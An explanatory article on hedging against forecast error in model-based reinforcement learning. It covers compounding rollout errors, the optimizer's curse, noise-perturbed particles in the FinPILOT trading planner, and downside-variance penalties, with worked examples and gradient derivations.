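# Hedging against forecast error in model-based reinforcement learning: noise-perturbed particles and downside-variance penalties

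## Why planning on a forecast magnifies its errors

Model-based reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will develop and uses the predictions to choose its actions. This reduces trial and error in the real world, because the program can try thousands of plans in simulation before it commits to one. But the predictions contain errors, and a search for the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to select a plan that will do worse than predicted. One family of hedges adds random noise to the forecast to produce many alternative futures, scores every plan on all of them, and lowers a plan's score for the futures in which it does badly.

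### A planner and its forecast

A controller runs the battery in a house with solar panels and a grid connection. Its possible actions each hour are to charge the battery, discharge it or leave it alone. The state is everything that affects the next hour, which here means the charge in the battery, the time of day, the sunshine and the price of electricity. The reward is the money earned or spent each hour, and the return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 per step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions for the next H hours, where H is the horizon.

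The controller cannot run a schedule on the real house and then take it back, so it runs the schedule through a learned model, a program fitted to past data that predicts the next state and the reward. One such simulated run is a rollout. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a paper on planners for simulated robots, score a sequence of H actions in a way that is typical of the field:

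$$\hat{Q}_H = \sum_{u=0}^{H-1} \gamma^u\, \hat{r}(\hat{s}_{t+u}, a_{t+u}) + \gamma^H\, \hat{V}(\hat{s}_{t+H})$$

The sum adds the predicted rewards along the rollout, and the last term is a learned estimate of the reward after the horizon. Hats mark predictions, each of which may contain error. The planner searches for the actions that maximize the total.

Most such planners use model predictive control. At noon the battery controller compares many schedules for the coming day, carries out only the first hour of the best one, reads the actual charge and price at one o'clock, and plans again from those readings.

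The battery example needs two kinds of prediction. The charge level depends on what the controller does, so predicting it takes a model that has the action as an input. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines a world model in the narrow reinforcement learning sense as this kind of model, a learned function from state and action to next state, together with a predictor of reward. Tomorrow's sunshine does not depend on the controller, and neither does the price of electricity as long as the house is too small to move the market, so an outside forecast is enough for both. The trading method FinPILOT, from *Plan Before You Trade* (2026), likewise takes future prices from a separately trained forecaster, then calculates profit from the prices, the holdings and the trading costs.

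A learned model has to predict whichever states the plan leads to, so a wide search can reach states that the training data hardly cover, such as a battery cycled far harder than any in the records. A weather forecast avoids this problem because the plan does not affect the weather. An outside forecast of this kind is also easier to audit, since its past errors are the same whatever the controller did, whereas a learned model can be checked against the records only for actions that somebody actually took. Both kinds are subject to the two problems that follow, although the first is more serious for learned models.

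### How errors compound

A model that predicts one step at a time must use each prediction as the input for the next. The effect of a small error then depends on the system. Suppose the model is off by one unit at every step, always in the same direction. If the system carries disturbances forward unchanged, the rollout is off by 5 units after five steps and by 30 after thirty. If it damps each disturbance by 10% per step, as a room does when it cools towards the temperature outside, the totals are about 4.1 and 9.6. If it amplifies them by 10% per step, as a tipping pole does, the totals are about 6.1 and 164.

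Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example of a model that fails this way even though it has the lowest possible one-step error. In a small video game called Shooter, a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the column of the target's bullseye earns 10 more. The bullseyes slide back and forth, and the model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so when a bullseye is in the middle, the model cannot tell which way it is heading. The model can predict everything else in the game perfectly. The harm goes beyond missing some bullseyes, because the one wrong pixel produces an image that the real game never shows. The model has no training data for such an image, so its next prediction contains more errors. After a few steps the predicted targets tend to vanish,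 which makes the model close to useless for deciding when to shoot. Talvitie also showed a rollout from another model of the same class, which made the same one-step errors on real images but recovered from its own bad images and remained useful.

His mathematics makes the same point. If rewards lie between 0 and M, the error in the predicted value of a policy over T steps is at most

$$\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\gamma^t - \gamma^T)\,\varepsilon_t ,$$

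where ε_t is the average distance between the real and the predicted probabilities of the next state at step t. With γ close to 1, the factor in front of ε_t comes to roughly M(T − t): a wrong transition can spoil every reward that is still to come. If the one-step error has the same size ε throughout, the whole bound is about MεT(T − 1)/2, which is 10Mε for five steps and 435Mε for thirty. This is a worst case, and Talvitie's complaint about it was that it can be very loose, because it gives a model no credit for recovering. It does show why people who build planners are wary of long rollouts.

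### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Compounding errors make the scores of plans noisy. The plan with the highest score then tends to be overrated, even if the noise is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let v be the true value of a plan and v̂ its score, and suppose that each score is right on average. Call the plan with the highest score i* and the plan that is truly best i′. Then

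$$\hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat{v}_{i'} - v_{i'} .$$

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than i′, and the second because no plan has a higher score than i*. The last expression is zero on average, so the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value. This expected gap is positive when the scores are noisy and other plans are close in value to the best one.

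The gap is easy to calculate when all plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of two plans then scores 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, the best of three 0.85 and the best of ten 1.54. For a hundred plans, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest draws. By symmetry, the highest is expected to be half that distance, about 2.51 standard deviations, above the mean. If the errors in the battery controller's scores have a standard deviation of 20 cents a day, the best-scoring of a hundred schedules will look about 50 cents a day better than it is, on average.

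The overestimate is largest when all the plans have the same true value. The further apart the true values are, the more often the best plan gets the highest score. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the original paper's figures for three plans. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen plan scores 0.54 standard deviations too high on average, rather than the 0.22 first published, and the best plan is chosen 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best plan is chosen 92% of the time.

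Assuming independent errors is also too simple, since a planner scores all its plans with the same forecast. Smith and Winkler noted that positively correlated errors weaken the effect: if an error raises every score by the same amount, picking the highest adds no further bias. But a single wrong number in a forecast seldom affects every plan equally. If the forecast price for six o'clock is too high, schedules that sell at six look too good and schedules that buy at six look too bad. For a trader who can bet either way on one price, the errors in the two scores are equal and opposite. If the bets are actually equally good, the better-looking one scores 0.80 standard deviations too high on average, against 0.56 for two independent errors. The curse can therefore persist when plans share a forecast, depending on how differently the plans rely on the part that is wrong.

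If all plans are equally good, a controller that trusts an inflated score earns less than it predicted, but no other plan would have earned more. The loss comes when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 1, with no error in its score, and ten unfamiliar plans are worth 0, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. About 82% of the time, at least one unfamiliar plan will score above 1, and the planner will choose a plan worth 0 over the one worth 1. Evers and colleagues describe the same mechanism in learned models. They note that where the model is inaccurate, the planner can find action sequences whose estimated return is higher than their real return.

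Deducting one standard deviation from every uncertain score cuts that 82% to about 21%. This is the basic idea of a conservative objective, which scores a plan below its mean predicted return because the return is uncertain. But the deduction also makes the planner more likely to reject a good plan. Suppose there is only one unfamiliar schedule, and its true value is 1.5. The planner rightly picks it 69% of the time without the deduction, but only 31% of the time with it.

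Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that combines each plan's score with a prior belief about what such plans are usually worth, then ranks the plans by the result. If the prior is right, the chosen plan does not, on average, fall short of its adjusted score. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probability distributions, and this objection is serious for a planner in an unfamiliar state. If all plans share one prior and their scores are equally noisy, the correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it pulls every score towards the same mean by the same proportion. With a shared prior, it can change the choice only if the planner can tell which scores are noisier. Similarly, a penalty that is equal for all plans does not change their ranking.

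That makes it important to estimate uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A battery model fitted only to summer data, for example, has a lot of it in January. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as whether a cloud passes at a given moment, and more data will not remove it. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree, since disagreement tends to grow where data are scarce. The optimizer's curse comes mostly from epistemic error, because a planner can average out the effect of clouds by scoring each schedule on many simulated afternoons, but an error in the battery model affects every simulation. If the planner scores each schedule on only one simulated afternoon,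 lucky weather also inflates the score of the schedule it chooses.

### Replanning, the simplest hedge

Model predictive control already hedges against forecast error, because the controller carries out only one step before it observes the state again. An error in the predicted state therefore lasts an hour instead of a day. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how much this helps for a simulated robot arm.

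The arm had to complete sixteen tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as opening a door or pushing an object, and the planner's only target was an image of the finished task. The model predicted a compressed numerical summary of the camera image, and the planner ranked actions by how close their predicted summaries were to the target's. At every control step, the planner ran three rounds of search with 100 candidate action sequences each. The experiment varied the length of the rollout and whether the planner received a new observation after every step or continued from its own predicted states. Each combination was tested on the same 320 episodes.

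| Rollout length | Own predictions only | New observation after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

With thirty-step rollouts, feedback turned 70 failed episodes into successes and 20 successes into failures. With five-step rollouts, it raised the success rate by only seven percentage points. The thirty-step planner used six times as much rollout computation, but with feedback it still succeeded in 47% of episodes when its search was cut to the five-step planner's budget.

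The long rollouts did better despite compounding error, contrary to what the worst-case bound would suggest, because short rollouts can fail even when predictions are perfect. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and kept the rollout at five steps. Success was 92% with targets five steps ahead and 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. When a rollout ends before the goal, the planner cannot distinguish a useful detour from a useless one. Shortening the horizon, the obvious way to limit compounding, can therefore lower success, and part of the gap between 52% and full success may have little to do with forecast error. Compounding error did reduce success in some cases. Without feedback, the longer rollout lowered success at closing a door from 85% to 35%.

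Replanning corrects the state from which the next rollout starts, but it does not change the model. A battery model that underestimates losses in cold weather will underestimate them again an hour later, and each new round of planning again picks the highest of many noisy scores. Replanning also cannot undo a step already carried out, which matters when a trade has incurred its costs or a battery is empty before the evening peak.

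A hedge against these errors has to change the scores themselves, which involves three choices. The first is how to add noise to the forecast so that the resulting futures, called particles, differ in the ways that real outcomes differ from predictions. The second is whether to penalise a plan for all variation in return across the particles or only for returns below its own average, and how much mean return to give up to reduce that variation. The third is when to apply the penalty. FinPILOT models its noise on the forecaster's past errors, penalises only downside variation, and applies both the noise and the penalty when it makes a decision. Evers and colleagues instead penalise disagreement within an ensemble, and only while their planner produces training targets for its policy.

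## How the noise-perturbed particles are built

FinPILOT manages a portfolio of either Dow Jones shares or foreign currencies and trades once a day. A policy trained beforehand divides the money between the assets and cash. Before each trade, FinPILOT scores this policy on the particles, adjusts it to raise the score, and carries out the allocation the adjusted policy gives for that day.

### From one forecast to 512 futures

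The forecast covers the next 50 trading days. For shares, a separate model predicts each combination of share and number of days ahead. None of these models takes another's prediction as input, so their errors do not compound as they would in a one-step model, but they can still be large.

FinPILOT measures the forecaster's errors on a validation year, which falls between the forecaster's training data and the test year. It compares the predictions with the actual prices and groups the errors by the number of days ahead, h. It then summarises each group in a covariance matrix Σ_h. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual errors, and the other entries measure how far two errors tend to move together. If a fall in the whole market makes the forecast too high for one bank, the forecasts for other banks are probably too high as well. If the noise left out this link, errors could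 cancel across a portfolio when in reality they would occur together.

Each particle is the forecast plus a draw of normally distributed (Gaussian) noise for every day ahead:

$$\varepsilon_h^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2\Sigma_h), \qquad \tilde{s}_{t+h}^{(k)} = \hat{s}_{t+h} + \varepsilon_h^{(k)}$$

Here ŝ is the forecast, s̃ is its noisy version, and k indexes the particles from 1 to K. *Plan Before You Trade* sets K to 512 for every market, policy and test year.

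The standard way to draw noise with covariance Σ_h is to find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ_h and multiply it by a vector of independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the forecast errors for two shares have standard deviations of 1% and 2% and a correlation of 0.5. L then has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1.73). Independent draws of 1 and −0.5 become an error of 1% for the first share and 1 − 0.87 = 0.13% for the second. The errors are correlated because the first draw affects both shares.

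The noise scale σ is 1, so the particles spread about as widely around the forecast as actual prices did in the validation year. An earlier version of the paper scaled the noise to the spread of the predictions, which requires no comparison with actual prices. With a weak forecaster, that makes the noise far too small, and all 512 simulated futures look much like the forecast. The share forecaster has an R² of about 0.016, so its squared errors are only about 1.6% smaller than those of a simple average of recent price changes. If its predictions are well calibrated, their variance is roughly 1.6% of the variance of actual price changes, and the errors account for the other 98.4%. The typical error is then nearly eight times as large as the typical variation in the predictions.

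Using past errors has weaknesses too. For thirty shares, each Σ_h has 465 distinct entries, and a year provides only about 250 trading days to estimate them from. If the validation year is calm and the test year is turbulent, the particles will be too closely spaced. Normally distributed noise also makes extreme days rarer than they are in real markets.

FinPILOT simulates the policy on every particle. On each of the fifty days, the policy chooses an allocation from the noisy state, and a formula gives the profit after trading costs. The score also includes a learned estimate of later profits, calculated from the last noisy state and weighted by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The average over 512 particles is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 4% (1/√512) of the standard deviation of returns across particles.

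### Why the particles stay the same within a decision

After drawing the particles, FinPILOT adjusts the policy twice. Each time, it calculates how the score would change with each policy parameter, then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the score. Both adjustments use the same 512 particles, and FinPILOT draws new ones the next day.

Reusing the particles makes it easier to tell a better policy from a luckier one. Suppose two versions of a policy earn returns with a standard deviation of $1,000 across particles, and their returns on the same particle have a correlation of 0.95 because the versions are nearly identical. If each version had its own 512 particles, the difference between their average returns would have a sampling error of about $63. If they shared the same 512 particles, most of the random variation would cancel, and the sampling error would fall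 to about $14. A true advantage of $30 would then usually be visible, whereas with separate particles it would be lost in the sampling error.

FinPILOT can reuse whole price paths because its trades do not affect prices. When a plan affects the states, the planner can reuse only the random numbers, usually by fixing the generator's seed.

Reusing one set of particles can let a search fit the policy to the accidents of that set, a small version of the optimizer's curse. *PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) tested fixed seeds on a standard control problem, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. Its method is a particle-based version of PILCO, a 2011 algorithm by Deisenroth and Rasmussen that learns a model from very few trials. It used 300 particles and evaluated policies 600 times between trials. With the least noisy version of the cart, a method that calculates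 slopes by differentiating through each rollout succeeded in 69% of 100 experiments with fresh random numbers and in 24% with a fixed seed. On a second problem, balancing a unicycle, it succeeded in 80% and 39%. However, when the method rebuilt its particles from a fitted normal distribution at every step, a fixed seed raised success on the least noisy cart from 63% to 74%.

FinPILOT has less opportunity to overfit its particles because it takes only two steps before drawing new ones. But policy changes carry over from day to day, so mistakes that the particles share across days can still build up.

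### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

FinPILOT draws the noise for each day ahead separately, from a matrix that covers only that day, so a particle's error on Tuesday is independent of its error on Wednesday. This matters for positions the policy holds for a long time, because the forecaster predicts one-day price changes and their errors add up.

If the errors on n days are independent and have the same variance s², their sum has variance ns². If one error persists unchanged through all n days, the sum is n times that error and has variance n²s². Over 50 days, the standard deviation of the sum is about 7.1 times the daily standard deviation in the first case and 50 times in the second. Most real errors fall between these two cases. The table assumes that the correlation between the errors on two days shrinks by the same factor with each extra day between them.

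| Correlation between one day's error and the next | Standard deviation of the 50-day sum, in multiples of the daily error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 50 |

For share prices, independence is a reasonable first approximation. With an R² near 0.016, most of the forecast error is the market's daily movement, which is only weakly correlated from day to day. But even a small persistent error has a large effect over fifty days. Suppose independent daily errors have a standard deviation of 1%, and the forecast also misjudges the average daily change by an amount that is constant over the horizon and has a standard deviation of 0.1%. The persistent error accounts for 1% of the variance on any one day and a third of the variance after fifty. Noise fitted to each day's errors separately would have nearly the right daily size but would miss almost all of that third.

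The opposite mistake is possible when a forecaster predicts price levels. If a planner adds independent noise to each level, a price that is too high on Tuesday tends to come back down on Wednesday. The errors in the daily changes then cancel, so the error over the whole horizon is no larger than the noise on the first and last prices.

A planner could preserve the timing of errors by taking the fifty consecutive errors of a past forecast and adding them, in order, to today's forecast. This keeps whatever persistence the past errors had, but a validation year contains only five non-overlapping sequences of that length.

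### Sampling from a model or an ensemble

A planner can also draw the particles from a model that predicts probabilities, instead of adding noise to a finished forecast. *Plan Before You Trade* mentions probabilistic forecasters as a possible extension. PIPPS uses a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction as a normal distribution. The variance combines the model's epistemic uncertainty with the random variation it has learned from the data. For each particle, the planner draws the next state from this distribution, uses that state as the input for the next prediction, and repeats.

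Noise from this procedure passes through the system's dynamics, so it can fade or grow along the rollout. In FinPILOT, the noise on one day doesn't affect the next day's forecast, so it neither fades nor grows.

Drawing new values at every step still misrepresents some kinds of uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a fixed quantity. A battery has one actual loss rate, even if it is unknown. If a particle gets a new loss rate every hour, the high and low values average out over a day, and the planner underestimates the uncertainty in the evening charge.

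PETS, a planner that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, offers two ways to assign ensemble members to particles. Each particle either switches to a randomly chosen member at every step or keeps the same member for the whole rollout. Suppose the members' predictions of hourly loss differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 kWh. After 24 hours, the standard deviation of the particles' charge levels is about 0.5 kWh if they switch members and 2.4 kWh if they keep them. Keeping the same member suits a loss rate that is unknown but constant, while switching suits errors that change from hour to hour. With five members, however, keeping them gives only five estimates of the loss rate, no matter how many particles there are. Each PETS member also predicts a probability distribution, so particles that share a member can still differ because of aleatoric uncertainty.

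When Parmas and colleagues left epistemic uncertainty out of the particles, success on the cart with ordinary noise fell only from 99% to 93%. They suggested that the model's default assumption made up for the omission. Where this model has no data, it predicts that the controls have no effect, so a policy can score well only by keeping the particles in regions where the model has data. Including epistemic uncertainty might matter more for a model without such a default.

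Another approach, used in PILCO, approximates all the predicted states at each step with a single normal distribution, even if they fall into separate groups. This helped on a version of the cart problem in which swinging the pole up from either side was equally good. With little noise, PILCO succeeded in 92% of experiments, against 54% for the best gradient method that used separate particles. Parmas and colleagues suggested that the single distribution kept the search on one route, whereas separate particles could split between the two. When only one direction was correct and the noise variance was four times the ordinary level, PILCO succeeded in 70% of experiments, against 95% with separate particles.

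### What averaging does to a score

Adding noise changes the objective even if the planner ignores the spread of returns and simply maximizes their average. Let J(s) be a plan's return in future s. Near the forecast ŝ, a standard approximation is

$$J(\hat{s}+\varepsilon) \approx J(\hat{s}) + g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top C\,\varepsilon ,$$

where g is the slope of the return and C is a matrix of its curvatures. The noise has mean zero, so the slope term disappears on average. If the noise has covariance Σ, the average of the last term is half the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of CΣ:

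$$\mathbb{E}\,[J(\hat{s}+\varepsilon)] \approx J(\hat{s}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(C\Sigma)$$

For a single uncertain quantity, noise shifts a plan's average return by half the curvature times the variance. Suppose one plan earns 10 if the forecast is exactly right, but its return drops quickly when the forecast is wrong in either direction, giving it a curvature of −4. Another earns 9.5 and has a curvature of −1. With a noise variance of 0.5, their average returns are 9.0 and 9.25, so averaging over the noise favors the second plan and provides a hedge even without any penalty.

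Noise can shift a plan's average return substantially when the plan runs into a limit. Suppose a battery has room for 2 kWh and the forecast is for exactly 2 kWh of surplus sunshine. Extra sunshine adds nothing, but any shortfall reduces the stored energy by the same amount. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 kWh, the battery stores 1.6 kWh on average instead of 2 kWh. Noise can also raise the average return when the return curves the other way. For example, a controller that can wait and sell only when the price is high gains from price variation.

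In FinPILOT, the profit on one day is proportional to that day's price changes. With fixed allocations, free trading and noise that is independent across days, the noise does not change a portfolio's average profit. In the full simulation it can, because the policy reacts to the noisy states. Suppose the policy responds to noise by moving 10% of the portfolio from one share to another every day. The sale and purchase together equal 20% of the portfolio's value, so a trading cost of 0.1% of the value traded adds up to about 1% of the portfolio over fifty days. Averaging over particles should therefore favour policies that react less to small changes in the forecast. Independent noise may also exaggerate this cost, since it gives the policy something new to react to each day.

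Averaging also smooths the score. If a plan looks excellent only in a narrow range of futures, perhaps because of a flaw in the model, most particles fall outside that range. A spike in the score ten points high and 0.1 units wide adds at most about 0.4 points to the average when the noise has a standard deviation of one unit.

A planner may be unable to calculate the slope of its average score accurately even when that average is smooth. Parmas and colleagues found that on the cart problem, the average score appeared smooth, but the slopes obtained by differentiating through each rollout could vary so much between particles that their average was useless. At one setting of the policy, the variance was about 400,000 times as large as at another, and they estimated that an accurate slope would take some 400 million particles. The variance was so large because each step in a long chain of predicted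 states amplified small differences. FinPILOT avoids such chains because its predicted prices do not depend on the policy.

### Two tests of added model noise

The experiments with PILCO and PIPPS show that extra noise in a model can help a planner, although not always by protecting it from forecast error. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, set a floor on the noise level in PILCO's model and raised any lower learned level to that floor. They trained controllers for a simulated pendulum under ideal conditions, then tested them with noisy observations and altered physical properties. The table gives the median return and its standard deviation across runs from ten random starts. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

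| Noise floor | No perturbation | Perturbation of 0.1 | Perturbation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −166 ± 1,736 | −186 ± 290 | −538 ± 191 |
| 0.01 | −213 ± 1,060 | −198 ± 202 | −518 ± 112 |
| 0.1 | −163 ± 26 | −167 ± 46 | −420 ± 76 |
| 0.2 | −171 ± 50 | −176 ± 144 | −430 ± 169 |

A floor of 0.1 greatly reduced the spread and improved the median under the strongest perturbation. Doubling the floor barely improved the median further and made the spread at least twice as wide under both perturbations in the table. Charvet and colleagues attribute the harm from a high floor to PILCO feeding its predictions back into the model. The extra noise accumulates along the rollout until the predicted states are too spread out to guide the controller.

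Spread fell most when there was no perturbation, so much of the benefit must have come from more reliable training. Without a floor, some of the ten starts never produced a working controller. Charvet and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection. If a unit change in the pendulum's physical properties changes its next state by at most K units, a floor of σ_low should cover property changes of up to σ_low/K. But a heavier pendulum causes similar errors at every step, and noise that varies independently from step to step covers such persistent errors less well than this one-step calculation suggests.

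Parmas and colleagues multiplied the variance of their model's noise by 100 (a tenfold increase in standard deviation) for the least noisy version of the cart, and success rose from 82% to 96%. The added noise helped because their method estimates the slope of the score partly by comparing particles that the noise has pushed in different directions, and when all the particles are close together there is almost nothing to compare. The improvement had little to do with forecast error. They tried only this one increase, so the result does not show how much added model noise would be too much.

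Other comparisons changed the noise in the simulated cart itself. Success was 99% at the ordinary noise level, which had a hundred times the variance of the least noisy version. It fell to 95% at four times the ordinary variance, 83% at nine times and 40% at sixteen times. These figures show how the method copes with a harder problem and do not establish a limit on how much noise a planner should add to its model.

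Noise can also improve a search without representing uncertainty about the future. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) repeatedly added fresh noise to the intermediate states of a plan to help the search escape bad solutions, such as a path through a wall. On an object-pushing task, the success rate was 54.8% without noise, 59.0% with a noise level of 0.5 and 50.6% with a level of 1. They judged success inside the learned model, so the experiment could not show whether the noise protects against the model's errors.

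### When past errors are a poor guide

FinPILOT's noise has a mean of zero and the same covariance throughout a test year. A planner may do better if it can predict the direction of an error. Donley and Moore (2026), in *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations*, studied such a case in a simulated aircraft landing on a ship's deck.

The aircraft has a separate program, called an estimator, that calculates its position relative to the deck from cameras and motion sensors. Shortly before landing, the aircraft raises its nose and the deck leaves the camera's view. The estimator does not receive the planner's commands, so its error grows in a direction that the planner can partly predict. If U is the command, B is its effect on the aircraft's state, and Û is what the estimator's own information would lead one to expect of the command, the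 average error under certain conditions is

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = B\,(U - \hat{U}) .$$

An estimator can therefore be right on average given its own information and still be wrong in a predictable direction given the planner's.

Extra noise cannot always represent this kind of error. Suppose the predicted error is 2 units when the deck comes back into view, and there is a 50% chance that the estimator accepts the camera's next correction, which would reduce the error to 0.4 units. The possible futures form two groups, with average errors of 0.4 and 2 units. A common shortcut assumes that a weaker correction is certain to arrive, which places the prediction between the groups. In a similar example by Donley and Moore, a band of two standard deviations around that prediction contained fewer than 2% of the possible futures. When the calculation accounted for the distance between the groups, the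 band contained more than 99%. A planner with particles could represent both groups by choosing at random, for each particle, whether the correction arrives.

Donley and Moore first tested the full planner with an artificial estimator whose error they had specified. The planner landed successfully in 8 of 16 trials, against 6 of 16 for a planner that assumed an average error of zero and penalised only the error's spread. That difference is too small to establish an advantage. The improvement in predicting the error was much clearer. For forecasts more than two seconds ahead, the actual error was 5.7 times what the zero-average planner predicted, but only 1.3 times what the full planner predicted.

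With a more realistic estimator, Donley and Moore had to fit the error model to data. In one evaluation, the fitted model reduced overall prediction loss by 2.33% compared with assuming an average error of zero. All of the gain came from flight far from the target or at high speed, where the loss fell by 5.52%. The fitted model did 1.01% worse than assuming zero at intermediate range and 3.0% worse near the deck. Every landing ends near the deck, so a planner using this model would have worse error predictions just before touchdown, despite the better overall average.

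## How the downside-variance penalty works

Simulating a policy on 512 particles gives 512 returns, which a planner has to reduce to one score. FinPILOT takes their mean and subtracts a penalty for the returns below it.

### The objective

Let J_k be the return on particle k and J̄ the mean over all K particles. The downside variance D is the mean squared shortfall below J̄, with returns above J̄ counting as zero. Its square root is the downside deviation d, or semideviation. *Plan Before You Trade* maximizes

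$$\bar J-\lambda\sqrt{D+\epsilon}\,,\qquad D=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min(J_k-\bar J,\,0)^2 .$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much mean return the planner will give up to reduce the downside deviation by one unit. The constant ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero when all returns are equal. FinPILOT measures returns in dollars, so √ε is a hundredth of a cent, too small to matter otherwise.

Five equally likely particles are enough to show how the score behaves.

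| Plan | Returns | Mean | Standard deviation | Downside deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.24 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.89 |

Plans B and C have the same mean return, so they tie without a penalty, and C scores higher for any positive λ. All of B's downside variance comes from the one particle that returns 0. Its shortfall is 5, so the downside variance is 25 divided by five particles, or 5, and the downside deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Plan A earns 1 less than B on average but has no downside deviation, so it scores higher than B when 2.24λ exceeds 1, that is, when λ exceeds about 0.45.

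Dividing by all five particles penalizes a rare shortfall less than a common one. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* that some authors average only over the outcomes below the mean. B's downside variance would then be 25, and a shortfall of 5 would receive the same penalty whether it occurred in one future out of five or one out of five hundred.

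C never returns less than A, so a planner has no good reason to choose A over C. The downside penalty still gives C a small deduction, because the 9 raises the mean above the four 4s, which then count as shortfalls. A scores higher than C once λ exceeds 1.12. If the penalty used the ordinary standard deviation, A would score higher once λ exceeded 0.5.

### How the penalty changes the update

FinPILOT adjusts the policy along the gradient of the score, which is its slope with respect to each policy parameter. Let u_k be the shortfall of particle k, which is zero for particles above the mean, and let m be the average shortfall over all K particles. The chain rule gives the gradient of the downside deviation:

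$$\nabla d=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_k u_k\,(\nabla\bar J-\nabla J_k)$$

Subtracting λ times this from the gradient of the mean, and collecting the terms for each particle, gives

$$\nabla(\bar J-\lambda d)=\frac1K\sum_k\Big[1+\frac{\lambda(u_k-m)}{d}\Big]\nabla J_k .$$

The bracket is the weight of particle k in the update, and the weights average 1. Every particle above the mean has the same reduced weight, 1 − λm/d, and a particle below the mean has that weight plus an amount proportional to its shortfall. For plan B with λ = 0.5, the particle that returns 0 has a weight of 1.89 and each of the others has 0.78. If a change to the policy raised the worst return by 1 and lowered each of the other four by 0.4, the mean would fall by 0.12 but the score would rise by about 0.13, so the update moves the policy in that direction.

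FinPILOT simplifies the calculation by treating the mean inside the penalty as a constant. This drops the term with m, leaving weights of 1 + λu_k/d, which average 1 + λm/d instead of 1. Dividing by that average shows what the shortcut does:

$$\frac{1+\lambda u_k/d}{1+\lambda m/d}=1+\frac{\lambda'(u_k-m)}{d}\,,\qquad \lambda'=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda m/d}$$

Apart from the tiny effect of ε, the update therefore points in the same direction as the exact gradient for a smaller penalty weight λ′. For normally distributed returns, m/d is 0.56, so the largest weight FinPILOT tests, 0.15, has the effect of a weight of 0.138. The update is also larger by a factor of 1 + λm/d, but this matters little because FinPILOT uses the Adam optimizer, which divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

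The error grows with the penalty weight. At λ = 1, normally distributed returns give a λ′ of 0.64. In *Mean-Semivariance Policy Optimization via Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Ma and colleagues tested the same shortcut on a choice between three actions with random rewards. They penalized semivariance, another name for downside variance, with a weight of 1. The shortcut failed to optimize the intended objective, while a version that included the policy's effect on the mean succeeded. The shortcut failed because it replaces a semivariance weight β with β/(1 + 2βm), so if rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 1 acts like 0.56.

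One advantage of the shortcut is that, with the mean held constant, no particle gets a negative weight, however large the penalty weight λ is. The exact gradient gives particles above the mean a negative weight when λ exceeds d/m, and the planner then starts to lower good returns to reduce the spread.

FinPILOT also treats its estimate of profits after day 50 as a constant, so the gradient includes the policy's effect on profits from the fifty simulated days but not on later profits. The estimate still affects which particles fall below the mean and by how much, so a particle can get extra weight because its estimated later profits are low.

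### When only the downside matters

If returns are symmetric around their mean, the squared deviations below it make up half the total, so the downside variance is half the variance and the downside deviation is the standard deviation divided by √2. Penalizing downside deviation with a weight of λ then gives the same ranking as penalizing standard deviation with a weight of about 0.71λ, so the choice between them affects decisions only when returns are skewed.

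FinPILOT's simulated returns may be close to symmetric, because its noise is normally distributed and, with fixed allocations, each day's profit is proportional to that day's price changes. If the portfolio's daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, compounding over fifty days skews the total return slightly upwards, but the downside deviation is only about 3% smaller than the symmetric formula gives. The policy's reactions to the noisy states could add more skew. Without that extra skew, penalizing the standard deviation instead of the downside deviation would lead to almost the same trades.

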